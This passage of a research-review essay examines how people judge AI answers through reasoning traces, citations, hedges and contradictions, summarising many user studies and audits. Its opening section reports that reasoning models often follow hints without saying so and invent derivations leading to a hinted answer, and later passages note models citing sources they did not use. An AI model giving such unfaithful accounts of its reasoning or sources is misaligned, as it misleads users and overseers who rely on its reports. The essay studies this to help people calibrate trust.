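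*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 review, reports that a model may also invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer, or correct a mistake internally but leave it in its written steps. A reader who notices such a mistake could wrongly reject a right answer.

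Some traces are more misleading than others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect. Researchers also cut traces short, insert mistakes or reword them to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. How far a user should believe a model's account of its reasoning therefore varies from case to case.

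Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each single step contributed. They stopped a model after each step, had it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step is then

importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

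In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. That remark did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote, in much the same style, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently.

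Steps that mattered were rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in one set of maths problems. Du and colleagues then trained language models to pick them out from the text. Among the steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. The difference may be partly because wrong answers often appeared abruptly at the end, which made the decisive step easy to guess.

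The researchers also gave a model 100 personal stories in which readers strongly agreed that the writer had been in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's reasoning traces contained at least one step that mattered to the answer. When a hint suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. It still wrote out its reasoning, but the answer was mostly settled beforehand, and only 15% of the traces contained a step that mattered to it.

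The models that produced these traces were small, most of the problems were mathematical, and other language models, not people, tried to find the important steps. A step with a low score may still be necessary. If a model would reliably work out the same intermediate result, writing it down doesn't change the probabilities, even though the answer depends on that result. The experiments are good evidence that a step's wording is a poor guide to its role, but weaker evidence about how today's largest models arrive at their answers.

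Displayed thinking can also influence people when there is no calculation to follow. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or no thoughts. How much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it differed significantly between these versions. The researchers describe such displays as a form of self-presentation.

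### Steps that make checking possible

Unfaithful steps can still be useful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether an explanation helps a person check the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, even if the AI reached its answer some other way.

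People can check some calculations that they couldn't do themselves. Someone who cannot solve x³ + 2x = 33 can still confirm that x = 3 works, because 27 + 6 = 33. A short line showing that substitution would be more useful to them than a long account of how the model found the number, even an accurate one.

Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 tasks, such as predicting reoffending, detecting fake reviews and answering trivia questions, to find cases in which a person with an AI did better than either alone. Explanations appeared to make this possible in only five tasks, the same five in which they judged that the explanation let people check the answer. In three other tasks, the pair did better than either alone with or without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves while reviewing published results, so knowing that an explanation had helped may have made them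 more likely to call it checkable.

An explanation can help even if it doesn't make an answer completely checkable. Fok and Weld suggest that a line covering 90% of the path through the maze would still save enough effort to be useful. But the explanation has to fit the question. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest. The person would need to see the shortest path to each. Much everyday advice involves a similar comparison. An explanation of why one pension plan is good does not show that it is the best one on offer.

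The reader must also know what a valid step looks like. Anyone can see whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, but a step in the exam problems might rely on a rule for integrating symmetric functions. One-sided explanations may have done so little for people who could not solve the problem because they could not tell whether the steps were valid.

When a user can follow only some of the steps, the benefit depends on where the errors are likely to be. Suppose that the user never objects to a sound step, and let c be the chance that an error in a wrong answer lies in a step the user can check. If the user finds nothing wrong, then

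P(wrong | no error found) = P(wrong) × (1 − c) / [P(wrong) × (1 − c) + P(right)]

An example with invented numbers shows a general difficulty with checking only some of a model's steps. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a user can check four steps in ten, and errors are equally likely in all of them, then finding no errors lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 13%. But models are more likely to go wrong in the difficult steps, which are also the ones a layperson cannot follow. If only one error in ten lies in the easy steps, the chance falls only to 18%, so a user who feels reassured after checking them has learned very little.

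Plain step-by-step text can help people find errors when they can follow every step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge with six kinds of explanation, some containing a planted error. With ordinary step-by-step text, people found 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound explanations. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound explanations. Most people still preferred the planned format, though only narrowly.

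These percentages are based on small numbers. The two false-alarm rates, for example, correspond to 2 and 5 cases out of 26. The explanations were also only about four steps long, and the problems were far easier than the exam questions. The results show that people can check steps they understand, and that their preferred format may not be the most helpful.

Better displays may make checking easier. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports an experiment with 125 people. Interactive versions of a model's steps helped them perform better on maths problems than the usual block of text. They were also slightly faster, taking 57.9 seconds with a clickable graph and 64.7 seconds with the text. For factual claims, building the explanation from the evidence itself may help. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*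 (2026), explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice than no explanation did. The researchers warn that a system could still mislead people through the evidence it selects.

Users who cannot check an answer can still consider how often the system is right. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an answer is not inappropriate just because it turns out to be wrong. They consider it reasonable for people to follow an adviser they can expect to do better than they would themselves. By that standard, participants in the exam experiment had little reason to rely on an AI that was right half the time, but users of a far more accurate model often have good reason. The model's steps are useful when they can reveal that a particular answer is wrong.

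The parent with the two medicines may be unable to check most steps in an explanation. But if one step is that only the first medicine contains paracetamol, the parent can read the ingredients on both boxes. If the second box also lists paracetamol, the parent has found a serious error without knowing any pharmacology. If it does not, that step is correct, but the parent still does not know whether the two medicines are safe together.

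## Citations that users do not open

Many chat products put numbered links to web pages beside their statements, so readers can check an answer against something the model did not write. Most readers don't open the links, but are reassured by them anyway.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a sidebar of the Edge browser. The students had used other assistants but not Copilot. Each thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend visit to a city. The researchers then asked why they thought Copilot had chosen particular information and links.

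The students knew that language models make things up, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. But on matters of fact they trusted the links, whatever website they led to, and usually felt no need to open them. P14 liked having "actual data I can trace". P16 would not open a link if the answer already contained the necessary information, saying, "I don't want to spend more time on it." Seymour and colleagues suggest that the university setting contributed to this, because students are used to academic papers with accurate references.

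Participants who did intend to check an answer often planned to use a search engine. P19, for example, would "look deeper in the traditional way, Google". But Copilot bases its answers on Bing results, and most participants correctly assumed that it searched the web and summarised what it found. A second search may well lead to the same pages, which could reveal a mistake in Copilot's summary but not a mistake in the pages themselves.

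### Sage and Thyme

Participant P04 asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The possible drawbacks included excessive bleeding or bruising. While looking through the links, P04 said that addresses ending in .org or .org.uk are usually more legitimate. P04 opened one and saw that it belonged to an NHS Foundation Trust, part of Britain's public health service. P04 was about to draw a conclusion from this when the interviewer asked what the website was about.

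The page was about Sage and Thyme, a training course that teaches people how to structure a conversation with someone in distress. The name is a mnemonic unrelated to herbs. P04 recognised that the page was off-topic but still considered the health claims correct. When the interviewer asked why, P04 mentioned "how logical it is", said that the text was not "completely off-topic", and could imagine bleeding or bruising as a drawback. P04 added that the unrelated website "might make me think, like, oh, is this true or not?"

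P04 did more than most participants by opening the link, but began by judging the address and the institution. Both are sensible checks, but here they made the error harder to notice because the health service is a good source on health. When the page proved irrelevant, P04 went back to judging whether the claim was plausible and on topic, much as the PowerPoint users had judged their instructions. The claim about bleeding may be true, and another of the links did seem relevant to P04. An irrelevant page does not show that a claim is false, so P04's mild doubt was reasonable, though it took a question from the interviewer to prompt it.

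### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how much citations add to trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when participants moved the mouse over it.

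The researchers added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer. For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers searched Google for the finished answer and cited the top results. The other 87 saw links taken from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about slow cookers.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

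Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but the 0.13-point gain is weak evidence for this. They did not test that gain separately, and a difference between groups of this size has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points. They also treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true margins of error would be almost twice as wide. The gain from relevant citations would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random ones would not.

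That 0.27-point difference is puzzling, because participants could discover that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for just 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. To produce the difference, the people who looked would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points. They gave answers with random citations an average of 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

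Participants who did not open a citation saw only a number in brackets, whether the citation was random or relevant. The best estimate of what an unopened citation adds may be the overall difference between answers with and without citations, which is about 0.4 points. This is a small effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

A larger experiment also found that links had a small effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed Americans Google's AI summaries for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The 785 people who saw the links rated the summaries 0.09 points higher on a seven-point scale than the 814 who saw the same text without links (p = 0.03 in the more conservative of two tests).

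For seven of the nine searches, Li and Aral also made versions of the summary in which one link was broken or irrelevant and the others still worked. Neither change had a detectable effect on trust. The estimate for broken links is fairly precise, and the result makes sense because nobody can tell that a link is broken without clicking it. For irrelevant links, the margin of error was larger than the whole effect of having links, so people may have reacted to some extent.

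Neither experiment compared people's trust in right and wrong answers, so neither shows whether citations help people tell them apart. The next section describes an experiment that combined sources with explanations and comes closer to answering that question.

### Did checking lower trust?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked. But participants chose which citations to look at, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

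The theory in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* favours this explanation. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone involves not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for instance, does not stand over the car during the repair. On this view, doubt comes before checking. The paper's supplement accordingly uses trust to predict checking, although such a regression cannot establish which came first.

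The supplement also reports that people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. If finding an irrelevant address had seriously damaged their trust, some of the damage would probably have lasted. This is only indirect evidence, since people might lose confidence in one answer without becoming suspicious of the next. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose at random which citations people must open.

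If people check mostly when they doubt a statement, they will tend to miss the errors that matter most. A false statement that fits what the user expects raises no doubt, so the user has no particular reason to open the link beside it.

### How often the links support the answer

How safely users can leave links unopened depends on how often the linked pages support the statements that cite them. Auditors study this by collecting answers and checking them against the linked pages, usually with the help of another model.

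For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They used a classifier to judge whether the cited pages supported each of 12,175 statements. Human coders checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 81. Where they disagreed, the coders were usually more lenient, so the researchers also calculated a corrected figure.

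Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They split each answer into single factual statements and had a language model check each one against the pages the answer cited. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave unsolved biomedical research questions to three models that anyone can download, and examined 4,649 citations that led to real papers or records.

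| Audit | Answers examined | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's AI Overviews on health | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Perplexity | 86.0% |
| | GPT-5 | 84.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 82.8% |
| | Qwen Chat | 74.1% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three downloadable models on biomedical research | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |

The studies tested different products, but they also used different questions and methods. Fact-checkers had already written articles about the claims that Vykopal and colleagues used, so the assistants could easily find pages that addressed them directly. When a passage had no link of its own, the researchers compared it with every page cited in the conversation, which made them more likely to find support. The health questions were often long and complicated, and answers to the more complex ones were less well supported.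 The corrected figure for the health summaries is also uncertain, with a margin of 45% to 69%. Agnoli and colleagues mention another audit of AI Overviews, on simpler questions outside medicine, in which only 11% of claims lacked support.

When the page cited beside a claim does not support it, the support is sometimes on another page that the same answer cites, or on one that the assistant found in its search but never cited, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). A user who opened only the adjacent link would miss that support and might wrongly reject the claim. In other cases, no source supports the claim. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, Google's summary said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

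A page can also support a statement that is wrong for the question. When Li and Aral collected their summaries in early 2024, Google's answer about how governments fight inflation recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are policies against deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link would have found that the article recommended these policies, and would have had to notice from the title that they were for the opposite problem.

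Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well a summary's statements matched their sources and how the summary scored on criteria written by doctors (correlation 0.01). Of the points that summaries lost for accuracy, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% were for saying something wrong, so the scores do not quite measure whether supported statements are more likely to be true. Links give little indication of what an answer omits. A reader could open all of them, find that every page supported the answer, and still miss a warning that a doctor would have included.

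### Why an unopened link reassures people

P14 was reassured that the data could be traced, and in many settings that is a good reason to believe a claim. Authors who cite a source risk embarrassment if a reader looks it up and finds that it does not support the claim. Careful authors therefore check their citations, which means that even readers who never look up a source benefit from those who do.

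This protection depends on how many people read the same text. If each of n readers has an independent chance c of checking a citation, then

P(at least one reader checks) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of checking a given citation. The chance that at least one reader checks it is then about 99% for an article with 500 readers, but only 1% for a chat answer with one reader. Someone who finds an error in an article can also ask the journal to correct it for everyone. A user who finds an error in a private chat has no easy way to warn other people, who may have received differently worded answers with different links.

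Lawyers' citations ordinarily carry the same assurance, because a lawyer who cites a decision has normally found and read it. That is why the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, where attorneys submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, could pass for research that the system had not done. But other readers of a court filing, such as the judge and the opposing side, have a strong reason to look up the decisions, whereas only P04 had any reason to look up the page about thyme.

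For a chatbot, auditors can partly take the place of those other readers. They cannot check the answer a particular user receives, but they can check thousands of similar ones and publish the results, which gives the developer a reason to improve the links. A user who knows that a product's links usually support its statements on the kind of question being asked can reasonably take an unopened link as evidence for the statement. The user would be wrong about one time in seven at the rate Vykopal and colleagues found for Perplexity, and more than two times in five at the corrected rate for Google's health summaries, though few users are likely to know either figure.

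It is less reasonable to infer that an answer is good just because it has links. In the health audit, summaries without sources scored about as well as those with sources, earning 40.4% of the available points on the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions and found no significant relationship between how often a model cited a source and how often it was right, although six models are too few to rule one out. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

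One reason may be that a model can cite a source without having used it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes van Dort and Heuss's study of the internals of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Ding and colleagues did something similar by hand when they searched for sources to fit finished answers, and their participants had no way of knowing that the sources were added afterward.

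### Links make checking possible

A defender of citations could accept all this and still argue that a link gives people something to check. Without one, someone who doubted the claim about bleeding would have to find a source on their own. Users may also benefit from opening only the link beside the statement that matters most.

This benefit depends on people opening links when it matters, but they rarely open any. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The data covered 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked a link in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in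 15% when there was none.

Many searches are for trivial things that nobody needs to verify, so a low click rate is not always a sign of carelessness. The summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others, so they may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%. People may also behave differently in a chat window than on a search page. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations looked at one or more of them over ten questions, but they only had to move the mouse to do so, and they were asked about their trust after every answer.

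If people open very few links, they will seldom find out how many are bad. The corrected figure for the health summaries was 43% of statements lacking support. At that rate, a user who opened the link for one statement in 100, chosen without regard to whether it was supported, would discover about one unsupported statement in every 230 statements.

Checking also takes time, and answers often have many links. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the citations in 600 English-language answers about mental health from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. A typical answer had 10 to 12. Answers about medication averaged 44, though some very long lists from ChatGPT probably inflated that average. At a minute per page, checking a typical answer would take 10 to 12 minutes, which is probably longer than most people would spend, and the average answer about medication would take about three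 quarters of an hour.

A little evidence suggests that people who open a source use what they find. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) gave quiz questions to six people, who could press a button to see the source of each answer. After looking, they accepted 57.8% of answers with a matching source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. With six participants, this is only a hint. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers did not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so the pilot doesn't show whether looking at the sources improved people's judgment.

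Users could easily catch some bad citations if they could see the evidence without clicking. The address of the thyme page contained the words "sage and thyme training", and the article on deflation had "deflation" in its title. A product could display each page's title and the sentence that supports the statement. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that would run the user's question through an ordinary search engine, so that checking takes almost no effort. They acknowledge that this would help only people who can recognise a good source.

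A model could still choose a misleading sentence, but the user would have far less to read. A parent who asks about two medicines is unlikely to open 44 pages, but could probably read one sentence in which a pharmacist names both.

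## Answers that express doubt or contradict themselves

A link helps only the users who open it, but anyone reading the answer can see a warning in its text. The warning may be a deliberate hedge or an accidental contradiction. Either might lead users to reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. Four of the eight answers were right. Everyone could search the web.

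One group saw only answers written as plain statements. Another group saw half of the answers begin with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the last group saw half begin with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
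|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right answers accepted | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Discrimination (points) | 21.5 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 42.6 |

(In the last column, "accepted" means that people gave the same answer as the AI without having seen it. The rows come from separate statistical models, so they do not add up exactly.)

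First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but none were significant. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

By these figures, first-person hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without causing underreliance, which is odd because the hedges were random. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group helps to explain this. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right answers by 3 or 4. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points and of right answers by about 12. The hedge on a particular answer therefore mostly made people less willing to accept it, right or wrong, and the impersonal version caused a good deal of underreliance.

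Most of the improvement in the first-person group also appeared in answers without a hedge. On those answers, the group's discrimination was about 36 points, compared with 21.5 in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing the assistant occasionally express doubt may have made people more careful with all of its answers. This breakdown was exploratory, and with only about 100 people in each group, some of the difference may be due to chance.

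People could be more careful because they had the web. Those in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Since the hedges carried no information, any gain in accuracy had to come from what people already knew or could find out. Someone unable to check an answer would have had a reason to doubt it but no way to settle the doubt.

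The wording also affected how people explained the doubt. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the system's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), so a company may be reluctant to adopt the wording that worked best.

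### Questions that mislead people

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for other cues that affect reliance. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering three questions each with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer as when they agreed with a right one.

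The researchers then had people try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Participants said they relied on explanations and sources, and that contradictions put them off. One participant, P8, had to work out whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. P8 noticed the contradiction, questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

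In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Some of Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web and did not tell them which answers were right.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
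|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When answers came with neither an explanation nor links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones. This happened because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions that people could not already answer, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the 50 people in a pilot study had got right. One question asked whether all people are born with fingerprints. Most people would presumably say yes, but a rare genetic condition leaves some without them. Theta therefore confirmed what the reader already believed when it wrongly said yes, and contradicted that belief when it correctly said no.

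A simple model separates following the AI from judging for oneself. Suppose that people adopt Theta's answer without question in a share *f* of cases, and otherwise use their own judgment, which is right in a share *k* of cases. Then

right answers accepted = f + (1 − f) × k

wrong answers accepted = f + (1 − f) × (1 − k)

For answers with nothing added, the percentages in the table give *f* = 0.45 and *k* = 0.40. These values fit a set of questions that misled most people in the pilot. With an explanation, *f* rises to 0.61 and *k* only to 0.44. With links, *f* falls slightly to 0.42 and *k* rises to 0.54. On this reading, explanations mainly made people follow the AI more, while links mainly improved their own judgment.

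The researchers' statistics support the part about links, whose effect on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without causing underreliance. These links were real and relevant, unlike the random citations in the previous section. People opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with about 76% among those who saw links but didn't open them. People chose whether to look, so opening links may not account for the whole difference.

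### Contradictions within an answer

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of over 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

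Kim and colleagues suggest drawing users' attention to contradictions to reduce overreliance. But none of the explanations for right answers in their experiment contained a contradiction, so it did not test whether people would reject right answers if the explanations contradicted themselves. The contradictions also tended to reveal the correct answer. For example, users could work it out by comparing the Brazilian figures.

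Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran the missing test with 604 people who used language models at most once or twice a week. They gave participants the same kind of questions and put contradictions into half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. One right answer said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies offer tours.

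Contradictions lowered agreement from 85.2% to 62.3%, but people's final answers were correct about as often, 45.1% of the time without contradictions and 44.9% with them. Since half of Theta's answers were right, agreement must have fallen about equally for right and wrong answers. Contradictions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance by about the same amount, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

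Participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines accepted even fewer of the contradictory answers (57.1%), which Chen and colleagues attribute to greater vigilance. If they too rejected right and wrong answers alike, the extra vigilance did not help them.

Rejecting contradictory answers may work better outside this experiment, because the researchers spread the contradictions evenly across right and wrong answers. In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT contradicted itself in three of 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of 12 for right ones. Those numbers are small, and the researchers got the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why a false answer was correct. An explanation that supports a false claim may well include facts that contradict it. But developers can also remove this signal through training, as Wen and colleagues did when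 they rewarded a model for persuading people.

### Several answers to the same question

A model may answer the same question differently on another try, but users who see only one answer won't know this has happened. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After guessing, participants read one, two or three passages generated with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

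People rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" The effect on reliance shows up among the people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, or from the majority answer if the passages disagreed:

| What people read | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
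| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone adopted their answer. This included 18 of the 19 people who had first guessed correctly and then saw passages that agreed on a wrong answer. When the passages disagreed, 71% of people switched to the majority answer if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. Another 11 people kept a wrong guess even though most of the passages were right. Disagreement therefore made people less likely to accept the majority answer but hardly better at telling whether it was right, although the groups were small enough that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

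Lee and colleagues conclude that disagreement between passages helped people understand the information. Average comprehension scores were similar with and without disagreement, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors including the share of passages that were right. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the passages disagree exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so holding the share fixed leaves no variation in disagreement to study. In a separate analysis of people who read three passages, the researchers partly avoided this problem by grouping the passages by what the majority said, and they found no significant benefit.

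How much should disagreement lower a reader's confidence? Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each attempt by the model is right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent. If three attempts agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

If they split two to one, the chance that the majority is right is

(0.8² × 0.2) / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 80%

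When answers split two to one, the majority answer is as likely to be right as a single answer, so a reader has no reason to trust it less. The reader only misses the extra assurance that agreement would have given. In practice, a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, so the chance that a unanimous answer is right is below 98%.

Some participants chose the passage that matched what they already knew instead of counting passages, and one chose the passage that seemed more "fluent". A second answer might have helped participants rely less on fluency, which is a weak cue, but this participant still relied on it.

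### Comparing an answer with its source

Readers can also look for contradictions between an answer and the text it came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping readers do this. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

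| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 59% |
| Discrimination (points) | about 65 | about 65 | about 39 |

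The last three rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show a difference between the groups even though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Most of the answers were right, and people who read the model's explanation rarely rejected a right answer, which offset their acceptance of more than half of the wrong ones.

People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the selected paragraphs as with the whole article, and took less than three quarters of the time. But they rejected about 16% of right answers with the paragraphs and 9% with the whole article. Acceptance fell mainly for answers that summarised or listed several things. Irons and colleagues suggest that the three paragraphs sometimes lacked the necessary information, and that people then preferred to reject the answer. A user who finds no support in an excerpt may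 need to read further before concluding that the answer is wrong.

The model's explanation probably produced a worse result than a genuine check would have. The researchers told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed it to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes included objections to wrong answers anyway. An AI asked to give both sides, as in the exam experiment described earlier, might have misled people less.

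### Does a model's doubt track its errors?

One objection to hedging is that it helps only if the model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Random doubt did seem to help in the medical experiment, but people could search the web and the assistant was wrong half the time. With a more accurate assistant, random doubt would do more harm than good. If 95 of 100 answers were right and people reacted to impersonal hedges as they did in that experiment, hedging all 100 would make them reject about 11 more right answers but catch less than one more wrong answer.

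If the assistant had hedged every wrong answer and no right one, and people had reacted to hedges in the same way, they would have accepted 94.8% of right answers and still accepted 52.0% of wrong ones. The gap between those rates would have been about 43 points instead of the actual 29. People might react more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable, but to learn that they were reliable, people would first have to find out which answers were wrong.

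Selective hedging could also backfire if users took the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. The medical experiment gives little sign of this. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers without a hedge, almost exactly the same share as people who never saw a hedge.

Recent models differ widely in how well they know when they are wrong. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the results with

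Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

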